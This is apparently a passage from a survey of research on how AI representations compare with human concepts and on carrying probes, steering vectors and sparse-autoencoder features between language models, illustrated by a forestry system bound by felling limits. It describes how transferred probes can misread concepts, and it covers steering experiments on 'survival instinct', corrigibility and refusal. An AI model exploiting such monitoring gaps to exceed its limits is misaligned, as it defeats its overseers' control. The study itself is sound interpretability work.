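The results differed for typicality, or how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and computed the rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings. BERT reached 0.38 at its input layer. Most models that generate text one word at a time, as today's chatbots do, stayed below 0.15 whatever their size. The layers that separated categories best generally matched the human ratings less well than the input layer did. These results concern only distances between representations, so the same models might still rank birds correctly if asked.

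Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their categories more than people do, at the expense of nuance. They score a grouping by adding two terms. The first is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is, so eight items give 1 bit in two groups of four and 3 bits in eight groups of one. The second is the average squared distance from an item to its group's centre in the model's space. The models' groups scored better than human categories on this sum. This is weak evidence that models and people use different strategies, because the models' groups came from k-means, which picks groups to minimise the second term, and categories that people made for other purposes were unlikely to score as well.

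They also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its match with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved only gradually. For object categories, size makes no clear difference. Small models already have the broad groups, and larger ones do not better match people's sense of which members of a category are typical. This evidence excludes the largest commercial models because outside researchers cannot read their representations.

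### Perceptual detail

Two systems can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. If a person and a network each recognise 90% of pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, and so agree on 82%. Agreement above that level means they tend to fail on the same pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe earlier results of such comparisons as mixed. Networks trained on ImageNet made very different errors from people and relied more on texture and less on shape. Networks trained on more data made somewhat more human-like errors, but did not necessarily predict brain activity better.

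The first computer vision systems took human perception as a model, and Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, cite several studies in which modern networks depart from it. One of these, by Fel and colleagues (2022), also proposed a remedy, the neural harmonizer, which trains a network to classify pictures while relying on the parts that people marked as important. Other researchers have trained networks on human similarity judgements. A simple map like W can make a network worse at other tasks, so a later method, gLocal, brings the network's broad arrangement of pictures closer to people's while keeping each picture near the same neighbours.

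Rajabi and colleagues tested whether resemblance restored in this way extends to brain signals. Ten people had watched pictures flash by for a tenth of a second each while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A decoder then had to identify which of 200 pictures a person had seen by matching the recording to an image model's representations. The decoder was right 21% of the time with the ordinary DINOv2 model and 42% of the time with a version trained on human similarity judgements by a method called DreamSim. Versions made with gLocal and the harmonizer did about as well as ordinary models and only sometimes better. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that DreamSim's judgements capture the quick impressions that a brief flash produces. The gain was smaller when the decoder had to work on a person it had not been trained on, with DINOv2's accuracy rising only from 9.3% to 10.2%.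 The kind of resemblance that training restores therefore depends on the human data used.

None of these comparisons varies size. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, compared 25 models that generate images or video and found that the effect of size depends on what people are asked to notice. Such a model learns by predicting what has to change to turn a noisy picture into a clean one, and its average error, or loss, on a picture is a rough measure of how unexpected the picture is. Fukiage distorted pictures by flipping parts of them and computed two differences for each pair:

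- for the model, u = loss on the distorted picture − loss on the original;
- for people, h = average rating of the original − average rating of the distorted picture, on a scale of naturalness from 1 to 5.

If u is large on the same pairs as h, the model and people object to the same distortions.

One set of pairs used the Thatcher illusion. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face grotesque, but people barely notice it when the whole face is upside down. The models showed the same pattern. People's reaction fell from 2.73 standard deviations of their responses for upright faces to 1.09 for inverted ones, and the median model's fell from 2.24 to 0.84 standard deviations of its own. Across individual pairs, the median correlation between u and h was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for computer-drawn scenes with impossible shadows, reflections or lighting, though the best model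 reached 0.64 on those scenes.

Correlation with people's judgements rose with model size on faces and lighting overall, and in one family of models trained only on ImageNet. But it did not rise consistently within each type of distortion. For reflections on surfaces, larger models reacted more strongly to distortions but agreed no better with people about which ones looked wrong. People also objected strongly to a slightly wrong colour in a reflection, which the models penalised only weakly. Fukiage treats the comparison of sizes as exploratory, because models of different sizes also differ in design and training. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the older models, reached 0.83 on faces, close to the best score of 0.84.

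In one experiment, larger networks moved away from people. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Towards aligned body representations in vision models*, started from evidence that people reason about how objects move using a rough version of each object's shape, with the hollows partly filled in. In the original experiment, 50 people saw a polygon for a second, then a blank screen for two seconds, then the polygon again, sometimes with a small piece added. They were less sensitive to pieces added inside a hollow. Gizdov and colleagues gave the same pictures to networks that mark which pixels belong to an object, including six sizes of one design with between 3.8 and 84.7 million parameters. They measured each network's response as

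(marked area after − marked area before) / area of the added piece.

A network that traces the outline exactly scores 1. If a network had already marked 150 pixels of a hollow as part of the object, adding a 200-pixel piece there would enlarge its marked area by only 50 pixels, and it would score 0.25.

All the networks responded less to pieces in hollows, and the smaller networks filled in hollows much more than the larger ones. The difference between hollows and protruding parts shrank with size and with longer training. To turn the networks' scores into "changed" or "unchanged" answers, Gizdov and colleagues picked the threshold that best fitted the human data, which partly explains why the detection rates match. The trend with size does not depend on the threshold, but it may be weak evidence about larger networks in general, because the training rewarded exact outlines, and a network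 that gets better at exact outlines has to fill in less. People also had to remember the first polygon, while the networks processed each picture separately.

Even so, the example matters for a limit such as "stay two metres away from the building". If the building is U-shaped and a small network's outline fills in part of the courtyard, the limit keeps machines out of the courtyard. A larger network that traces the walls exactly may let a small machine drive in. The larger network's outline is more accurate, but the people who tested the limit on the smaller network may have relied on the filled-in outline.

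Another method looks for metamers, physically different pictures that look the same. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) altered photographs along directions taken from an image network's early, middle and late layers, and adjusted the size of the changes to find when people noticed them. People were less sensitive to changes in early-layer features than in late-layer ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the network's early processing matches human vision less well. They used only one network, so the experiment did not test the effect of size.

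As models get larger, they perceive faces and lighting overall more like people do, but their similarity to people on reflections doesn't change, and they become less like people on the outlines of hollow shapes. Anyone writing a limit that depends on a perceptual detail would therefore have to test models on that detail.

### Brain activity and the number of dimensions

The third method uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a slow and indirect measure of neural activity. A person listens to a story in the scanner, and a language model processes the transcript. Researchers fit a linear regression that predicts the fMRI signal from the model's activations and test it on data left out of the fit. The model's brain score is the correlation between the predicted and measured signals.

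Larger language models predict brain activity better. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, found that larger models improved prediction by 15% over smaller ones. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, found the same trend in 28 models. It held mainly within families, since newer families did better than older ones. The gain may stop fairly early, as *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters are already sufficient.

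One explanation is that larger models process language more as people do. Another, which *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) lists among several, is that brains and models both learn very general representations because they are exposed to similar language. A third is that larger models usually have more activations per word, which gives the regression more inputs.

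*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tests the third explanation on untrained networks. An untrained network still mixes recent words into thousands of fixed random combinations. Some of these happen to track things that affect the brain signal, such as how far into a passage a sentence comes, and the regression can pick them out. A wider untrained network produces more combinations. Subtracting the untrained network's score from the same network's score after training isolates the contribution of training.

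As an invented example, suppose a small model scores 0.10 before training and 0.20 after, while a large one scores 0.22 before and 0.24 after. The large model has the higher score after training, but training added only 0.02 to its score, compared with 0.10 for the small model.

Lin and colleagues used three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI recordings, all in English. Among 25 ordinary trained models, larger ones predicted significantly better on three of the five datasets, much as earlier studies had found. They then compared trained and untrained versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 512 and 5,120 activations per word, at four depths in the network. Larger untrained models also predicted better on four datasets, at every depth. The contribution of training fell significantly with size in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and depth. On three datasets, including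 both sets of fMRI recordings, it reached zero once the models had a few billion parameters.

Training would also add less if scores were already near the highest possible level, but Lin and colleagues checked this on two datasets and found most scores well below it. They conclude that larger models may be increasingly misaligned with how people process sentences. The experiment better supports the weaker conclusion that a rise in brain score with size is not in itself evidence that larger networks are more like people. Subtracting the untrained network's correlation from the trained network's does not show whether both predict the same part of the signal, so a large trained model could still share something with the brain that its untrained version lacks.

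Other evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues cite a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that selected the same number of activations from every model and found that brain prediction did not change with model size. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that they support a link between a model's capability and its similarity to the brain, although neither size nor ability to predict words fully explains it. Their review also includes a finding by Antonello and colleagues that widening a model without improving its performance could make brain prediction worse, which counts against the view that more dimensions explain the whole gain. How much of the gain comes from learning rather than width is uncertain, but it is probably small. Brain scores, like mKNN, are averages, so even a real gain would be weak evidence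 about any particular word.

### Abstract terms

Limits on a system also use abstract words. The company might tell its system to cut down no trees without the landowner's consent, or to do no lasting harm to a grove. The odd-one-out pictures show only concrete objects, and brain scores do not measure abstract words separately.

The closest evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The study used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for the parts of a model's representations that the model can put into words.

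1. Take a model's activations at some layer and measure how a small change in them would alter the activations in the final layer, at the current word and at every later one.
2. Average this effect over a thousand varied texts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for that layer.
3. For a new text, multiply the layer's activations by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns final-layer activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary.

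The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens before the model answered "Soccer". Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction made it answer "Rugby". Abstract words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer also ranked high, such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when a model was planning strategically.

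These word-like directions made up only 6–7% of the variance of the average concept's representation, but they strongly affect what the model reports. Swapping that part alone put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. When told to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, larger models tended to have the target word at the top of the lens more often.

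So language models have internal representations tied to human words, including abstract ones, and these representations govern what the models say. But the experiments do not test whether models and people apply a word to the same cases. The basic lens also detects only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. Much of what a model uses never appears in the lens. For example, when Claude continued a story set in the past, it used the correct tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only if someone had asked when the events happened.

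We therefore don't know how scale affects a network's likeness to people on abstract terms. The lens might rank "consent" first before every felling by a larger forestry system, yet the system might still count a landowner's failure to answer a letter as consent. Testing for this would require something like the typicality studies, in which people and models judge the same doubtful cases, but with words such as "consent" and "harm" instead of "bird" and "clothing".

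## Moving probes, steering directions and features between models

Similarity scores and comparisons with people describe a network's representations as a whole, but the forestry company needs to find one concept. It has a probe that reads the number of trees from its old system, and it has just trained a larger system. A new probe would need new labels, and its success would show only that the larger system's representations contain enough information to reproduce those labels. To test whether the old system is enough to locate the concept in the larger one, the company has to transfer the old probe using only unlabelled photographs that both systems have processed.

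### Fitting a map and translating a direction

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) give the same five-step procedure for carrying a direction from an old language model, A, to a new one, B.

1. Choose one layer in each model, usually at a similar relative depth.
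2. Run both models on the same ordinary text, without concept labels, and record the two representations, h_A and h_B, at matching places.
3. Fit a forward map, h_B ≈ M·h_A + b. The table of weights M and the offset b minimise the squared error, often with a penalty on large weights.
4. Fit a reverse map, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c, in the same way with the models exchanged.
5. Use the maps to translate a direction from A, and test it in B on labelled examples, next to B's own direction and a control such as a random one.

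The maps are fit without reference to the concept, so a translated direction works only if both models encode the concept along directions that fitting the maps on the text happened to align. M and N are usually not exact inverses, and they cannot be when the models have different numbers of activations. Chen and colleagues fit the two maps together and add a penalty when mapping activations through one and back through the other does not recover the original activations. Sadeghi and Becker fit each map separately.

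Steering vectors and probes need different translations. A steering vector is a displacement δ. If A's representation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the mapped representation moves by

[M·(h_A + δ) + b] − [M·h_A + b] = M·δ.

The offset cancels, so the steering vector in B is M·δ.

A probe with weights w gives the score w·h_A, apart from a constant. In model B there is no h_A to read, so the reverse map has to supply it:

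w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c,

where Nᵀ, the transpose of N, is N with its rows and columns swapped. The probe in B therefore has weights Nᵀw, and its score shifts by the constant w·c.

Suppose the old forestry system has two activations, the number of trees and the number of bushes in a photograph. The new system's first activation is the number of trees plus 2, and its second is the number of woody plants, trees and bushes combined. A photograph with 3 trees and 2 bushes is (3, 2) in the old system and (5, 5) in the new one. The old probe for trees has weights (1, 0), and the old steering vector for "one more tree" is also (1, 0).

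The reverse map gives the number of trees as the first activation minus 2, so the carried probe keeps the weights (1, 0) and gains the constant −2. The steering vector becomes (1, 1), because one more tree also means one more woody plant. The probe and steering directions, which were identical in the old system, now differ, so swapping them gives wrong results.

| Direction in the new system | As a probe (correct reading: 3 trees) | Added to the representation (correct result: 4 trees, 2 bushes) |
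|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), from the probe rule | 5 − 2 = 3 trees | 4 trees, 1 bush |
| (1, 1), from the steering rule | 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 trees | 4 trees, 2 bushes |

The two rules agree only in special cases, such as when the map is a pure rotation. Sadeghi and Becker also tried swapping the rules on real models and found that each kind of direction transfers well only under its own rule.

The constant matters when the probe is used to enforce a limit. Most studies judge a probe by whether it ranks examples correctly, and adding a constant to every output leaves the ranking unchanged. If the company dropped the −2, the carried probe would still rank photographs perfectly by number of trees. But it would read 10 when the system had felled 8 trees, so the saw would stop too early. If the dropped constant were positive, the probe would read too low and the saw would stop too late.

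### From small models to their larger relatives

Chen and colleagues used pairs of language models from three families: Pythia (70 and 160 million parameters), GPT-2 (small and medium) and Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). The models in each pair share a vocabulary as well as a family, which makes this the easy case for transfer. They fitted the map between each pair on ordinary web text.

They first tested the maps by running the lower layers of one model, mapping the result, and letting the upper layers of the other predict the next word fragment. When GPT-2 small fed GPT-2 medium, the prediction error was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium model alone. The larger model's upper layers could use the mapped representations but could not make up for what the smaller model lacked. In Gemma, the hybrid had an error of 3.28, worse than both the 2-billion-parameter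 model (2.52) and the 9-billion-parameter model (2.36). Mapping the larger Gemma model's representations into the smaller model's space and back raised its error by 13%, while the corresponding round trip raised the smaller model's error by less than 1%. So a linear map preserves much of what the Gemma models have in common and drops part of what only the larger one has.

The probe experiments used eight yes-or-no classification tasks. A probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was applied, without retraining, to the mapped representations of the 160-million-parameter model. Its average accuracy was about the same as that of a probe trained directly on the larger model. Other probes were built from a few features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Without retraining,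 these probes beat random features on most tasks but did poorly on the tasks about computer code and about which language a text is in. Retraining them on the same transferred features removed the gap. The features therefore contained the information needed for those tasks, but the original probe failed to detect it, so testing only a retrained probe would have overstated how well the transfer worked.

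Chen and colleagues tested whether a steering vector from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model could make the 9-billion-parameter model answer English prompts in another language. They took the difference between the smaller model's average representations of text in that language and of English text, mapped it to the larger model, and counted how many of 163 answers were in the target language.

| Language | Own vector of the 9-billion model | Vector carried from the 2-billion model |
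|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Without steering, the larger model almost never answered in these languages. For eleven of the twenty languages, the carried vector produced the target language at most 1% of the time, while in six of those eleven the larger model's own vector produced it between 17% and 55% of the time. The larger model's own vector barely worked in French and did not work in Italian, Dutch or Portuguese, so the carried vector's advantage in these languages is hard to interpret. The transfer also relied partly on the larger model, since the researchers set the steering strength by running text in the target language through that model.

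Transfer worked better for languages that are common in the kind of web text used to fit the map. The map may have had too few Czech sentences to learn from, or the two models may represent rarer languages differently. The correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues also found weaker transfer for instructions about the format of an answer. They suspect that those vectors depend on special markers in chat prompts, which never appeared in the text used for fitting.

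Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such maps should exist because models that share training data and a vocabulary draw on one universal set of features, which each model projects into its own, smaller space. If two models activate the same features with the same strengths, one model's representation is an affine function of the other's. The researchers fitted a map from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 9-billion-parameter one and gave the larger model multiple-choice questions about what it would say or do. On most tasks, steering vectors carried over from the smaller model shifted the larger model's preference between the two answers much as its own vectors did. Carried vectors also worked on a test of whether a model refuses requests.

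The agreement is encouraging, but Bello and colleagues mistakenly include the affine map's offset when they move the steering vector. A steering vector is a difference between two points, so the offset cancels. In the forestry example, including it would turn "one more tree" into (3, 1) instead of (1, 1), which adds three trees and removes two bushes. The error may be small if the offset is small relative to the mapped vector. Bello and colleagues also note that Oozeer and colleagues, working independently on the same problem, reported mixed or negative results for affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear one.

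Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, mapped between models without using shared text. A language model has an output vector for every word fragment, and scores a fragment by multiplying this vector with its final representation. The researchers found that output vectors have similar relative positions across Meta's Llama 3 models, and fitted a linear map between models on 100,000 of them. They then used the map to carry steering vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models to the 8-billion one. The behaviours they steered included sycophancy, a preference for immediate rewards, "survival instinct", and corrigibility, which here means accepting changes to one's own goals. Using questions with two possible answers, they measured how likely the model was to pick the one that shows the behaviour as they steered more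 strongly. In most cases, this probability changed similarly with the carried vectors and the model's own.

Their explanation of why this works also suggests a limit. Adding a fragment's output vector to a representation makes that fragment more likely, so a steering vector may act largely by promoting certain words. The words closest to the vector for preferring immediate rewards included "simpler" and "immediate", and those closest to its opposite included "wait" and "delay". The models may share a concept of patience, or they may share only a vocabulary in which "wait" has similar neighbours. An answer to a two-choice question can't distinguish these possibilities. The forestry company would want to know whether a transferred vector changes which trees the system fells, as well as which words it favours.

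### Across families, and before and after training

Sadeghi and Becker tested transfer between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They studied sentiment with restaurant and shop reviews, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They also asked whether the direction that best detects a concept is the best one for steering it.

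Within one model, they built a series of directions controlled by a single number λ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Δμ is the average representation of examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. Σ measures how much the representations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix, which treats all activations alike. With a small λ, the formula boosts faint activations that separate the groups cleanly, as dividing by variance did in the regression probes of Emneby and colleagues. With a very large λ, it reduces to Δμ.

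Sadeghi and Becker measured how well the concept could be read from each direction and how much steering along that direction changed the model's behaviour. They set the strength of each push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading had a small or moderate λ, and the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with Δμ. The pattern held when the same texts were used for reading and steering. These results extend the finding of Emneby and colleagues to classification and to newer models.

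They then fitted maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral snippets from Wikipedia and moved each direction by its own rule. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random one without it, so chance is 0.5. If B's own probe scores 0.96, it is 0.46 above chance, and a probe moved into B that keeps 85% of that margin scores about 0.89.

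Across twelve combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and less than the probes did in eleven of the twelve cases. Sadeghi and Becker conclude, with caveats, that the models are more alike in how a concept is read than in how it is changed. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds they had fixed in advance. All twelve come from only three models, and the maps fitted sentences about the concepts less well than neutral text, so the maps may account for part of the lost steering effect. AUROC also flattens differences near its maximum. On a scale without this problem, the probes kept only 65–79%, still more than the steering vectors did in nine of the twelve cases.

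These are the best transfers of a truth-related probe between model families among the experiments here. The probe separates answers that TruthfulQA labels true from answers it labels false. It does not test whether a model says something that it represents as false, so it is not a lie detector. Sadeghi and Becker add that truthfulness probes trained on one dataset can work poorly on others, and that they did not test theirs on any others.

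Another approach maps all the models into one common space instead of mapping between each pair. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained two small linear adapters for each of four models, one into the common space and one out of it, with small shared networks in between. They then froze the shared networks and attached a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its two adapters on unlabelled text. Probes trained on the first four models, applied unchanged to the fifth, had an average AUROC of 0.959 over nine concepts, compared with 0.966 on the models they were trained on.

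Some of the nine concepts are easy tests. For toxicity, the positive examples were comments that raters had called toxic and the negative examples came from a collection of news articles, so a probe could do well just by telling comments from news. The score dropped most on a harder contrast, between ambiguous and clarified versions of questions about social bias, where it fell from 0.956–0.988 on the original models to 0.853 on the new one.

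Kim and colleagues also screened their models before training. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to a reference model and tested whether it could match representations of the same text among 4,096 possibilities. Candidates succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time, and only the first group went into the study. This split matters more for the question of convergence than the high scores that followed, because the same procedure aligned some language models almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The failures might come from the choice of layer or from how activations are scaled, but a company could not assume that its next system would fall into the first group.

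None of these experiments applies an old probe unchanged to the same model after further training, as the forestry company could. Lee and colleagues found that the relative positions of word vectors in Llama 3 models were nearly identical before and after training to follow instructions. This result covers only word vectors, so it is weak evidence about concepts deeper in the network. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Kissane and colleagues which found, according to its title, that sparse autoencoders "(usually) transfer between base and chat models". But training a model to chat changes it less than training it until it distinguishes many more states of the world.

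### Shared dictionaries of features

Training a probe requires someone to name a concept first, while sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. An encoder scores a representation against every feature in a dictionary, often tens of thousands, and keeps only the highest scores, for example the top 32. A decoder then rebuilds the representation by adding up the directions of these active features, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the rebuilt version as accurate as possible. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe the feature in words, such as "nationalities".

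Because the stitching maps are affine, they can transfer a whole dictionary at once. Chen and colleagues mapped the larger model's representation into the smaller model's space, applied the smaller model's dictionary, and mapped the result back. This composition is itself a sparse autoencoder for the larger model, though at first a poor one. The share of variation it failed to reproduce was 0.42 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, against 0.21 for the original dictionary in the 2-billion-parameter model. For the Pythia pair, the shares were 0.52 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss partly to dimension. The transferred features can occupy only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, so they can't capture anything the larger model stores elsewhere.

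However, further training brought the transferred dictionary to about 90% explained variation with 30–50% less computation than training from a random start. Many of its features were therefore already near useful positions.

Some kinds of feature transferred more consistently than others. Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite each sentence five times with the same structure and different content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called features that fired on all versions structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and features that fired on only some versions semantic, such as one for food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently between the GPT-2 models, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. "Tree" is a semantic concept, so the company could learn little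 from an average transfer score about whether its own concept would transfer well.

A dictionary can also be trained for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from four developers, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variation as four separate dictionaries did. When 128 active features were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, about 59 on average were common to all four.

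Some of that agreement is built in, because training made all four models use a common set of active features, and half the time that set was chosen using one model alone. Two results are harder to attribute to this. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only their encoders and decoders. These models reached 97–101% of the variation explained by dictionaries trained for each of them alone. One was an instruction-trained version of a model used to build the dictionary. It lost nothing, but it was given a new encoder, so the result does not show that the old one would still have worked. The researchers also wrote eight matched pairs of texts for each of 13 families of concepts and looked for features that responded the same way in every model. Most candidates failed a check of what they responded to in other text, and the paper reports six that passed.

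The models agreed less on what the features do. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature on how well its description fits the inputs that activate it and on how strongly it pushes the model's output. Across pairs of models, these scores correlated at 0.52 and 0.48. Steering the same feature moved every model towards the same concept, except that some features that detect particular words steered none of them. The researchers describe the functional agreement as partial, and a limit on a model's behaviour depends on this kind of agreement.

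Kim and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 features in their common space, with 32 active at a time. For the same text in two models, the active sets had a Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by all features active in either model) of about 0.60, against 0.001 by chance. This means the two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. That is a lot of agreement, but the common space was trained to put the same text in the same place, and a quarter of each model's active features still differed.

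A further argument for a universal set of features appears to rest on a match no better than chance. Bello and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 features each for the two Gemma models. A linear map from the larger model's feature directions reproduced the smaller model's with an error of about 114, while randomly generated tables gave much larger errors. But this kind of error grows with the size of the entries, so the random tables are a fair comparison only if they match the real ones in overall size. If every feature direction has length 1, as is common, the smaller model's table has a total size of √16,384 = 128. The map has 3,584 numbers per feature, so fitting it to unrelated directions of length 1 would leave an error of about √(16,384 − 3,584) ≈ 113, which is about what the paper found. An error this close to chance would be unsurprising, because separately trained dictionaries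 list their features in no common order. The paper's steering results do not depend on this comparison.

### Why features split and go missing

Many different dictionaries can describe the same model. Ognev and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that separately trained dictionaries disagree on most features even when only the random starting point differs. Their own shared dictionary reproduced the activations about equally well in three training runs, with explained variation differing by at most 0.003 per model, but the three runs may still have found different features. So if the company's tree feature is missing from the new system's dictionary, it may also be missing from a second dictionary for the old system.

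Features also change with the size of the dictionary. For example, suppose a model always represents a conifer as (3, 1) and a broadleaved tree as (3, −1). The first activation indicates a tree, and the second distinguishes the two kinds. Suppose also that a sparse autoencoder can use only one feature at a time.

If the dictionary has room for only one feature, the best choice is the direction (1, 0). It rebuilds every tree as (3, 0), with a squared error of 1, and anyone who inspects it will call it "tree". If there is room for two, the best choice is one feature along (3, 1) and another along (3, −1), which rebuild every tree exactly. The "tree" feature is then replaced by "conifer" and "broadleaved tree", which researchers call feature splitting. It happens because a larger dictionary can lower the error by using its extra entries for finer categories. The model itself is unchanged, and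 a probe with weights (1, 0) still gives 3 for every tree. Ognev and colleagues found two separate features for the word "United", and they warn that the number of features overstates the number of concepts.

Absorption comes from the same pressure and is more dangerous for a limit. Suppose the model now represents spruces and pines as (3, 0) and aspens as (3, −1), again with one active feature at a time. Two features, along (1, 0) and (3, −1), rebuild everything exactly. A researcher would see the first fire on spruces and pines and call it "tree". But it does not fire on aspens, because the second feature already includes the tree part of their representation. Keeping "tree" active for aspens would require a second active feature for the difference, and training favours descriptions with fewer active features. If the company tied its limit to this "tree" feature, the system could fell every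 aspen without raising the count, although the model represents aspens as trees. Chanin and colleagues study both effects in *A is for Absorption*, which Chen and colleagues cite among the known limitations of the method.

A larger model might still split a concept in its own processing. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models could use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific semantic directions, while the structural directions stay similar. Counting features cannot test this when the larger model also gets a larger dictionary. A better test would be to transfer the smaller model's tree direction to the larger model, then check whether it still detects every kind of tree and whether steering with it still changes the model's behaviour towards all of them.

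### What the shared text leaves undecided

Even a map that fits its text perfectly can leave a concept's edges undetermined. Suppose the old forestry system has one activation, t, for the number of trees. The new system has two, the number of trunks p and the number of organisms q. The company fits the reverse map on photographs of spruce plantations, where every tree is one trunk and one organism, so p and q always equal t. The map has the form

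t ≈ a·p + d·q,

and every choice of weights with a + d = 1 fits perfectly. The usual penalty on large weights settles the matter by choosing a = d = ½, because ¼ + ¼ is smaller than the 1 that either weight would cost alone. The carried probe therefore reads (p + q)/2.

The probe's reading is always correct in the plantation. For an aspen grove with 19 trunks and one root system, the reading is (19 + 1)/2 = 10, so a system limited to felling ten trees could fell all 19 trunks. Neither a forester counting trunks nor a geneticist counting organisms would get 10. The probe passed every test on familiar photographs, but its reading of the grove came from a penalty unrelated to trees.

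Adding aspen groves to the shared photographs would fix the example, as long as the old system counts them as the company intends. Real maps have thousands of weights and fit imperfectly, so rare cases have little influence on them, which may explain the failures with Czech and Greek steering. The cases that test a limit tend to be rare, because if they were common, people would have noticed the ambiguity when they wrote the limit.

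The output also depends on the receiving model, even when that model can use the representations passed to it. Kim and colleagues translated representations from the lower half of Llama and passed them into the upper half of Qwen, partway through a sentence about which AI model was speaking. The hybrid identified itself as Qwen. Passing representations the other way produced Llama's usual answer. Across all model pairs, the hybrid's next word fragment matched that of the model supplying the upper layers 72–88% of the time.

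The concepts that have transferred so far include sentiment, the language of a reply, mathematics, mentions of dogs and answers to two-choice questions. None of the experiments transferred a quantity with a threshold, such as "at most ten trees", and none used examples chosen because people disagree about them. The models are also small compared with the frontier models of 2026. The largest, one of ten extra models that Kim and colleagues attached, has 14.8 billion parameters. The steering transfers within a model family went from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to models with 8 or 9 billion. Bello and colleagues ask at what size difference linear transfer breaks down, and whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

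## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero and other game-playing networks

Most of the networks described so far may have picked up human concepts from the human-made photographs and text they were trained on. Game-playing programs give a cleaner test, because some learn without any human examples and the best are far stronger than people. *PAWN* (2026) puts the first version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, at 2747 on the Elo rating scale and Stockfish 18 at 3692. Under the Elo formula, the first version would be expected to score less than half a point per hundred games against Stockfish 18. No person has ever reached 2900, although people and programs are rated against different opponents. Human concepts would also be more surprising in a program that only plays a game, because Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence applies least to it.

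AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself (self-play). It combines a neural network with a search. The chess network takes in the current position and the seven before it and passes them through 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations (256 per square). It has two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value between −1 and 1, which predicts the result of the game. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, makes 800 tries per move during self-play. Each try follows a line of promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the position reached. Later tries favor moves whose lines came out well. The network starts with random weights and learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the results of the games. Since the search usually chooses better moves than the policy alone, the network improves by imitating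 it, and the better network improves the search.

### Reading Stockfish's concepts from AlphaZero

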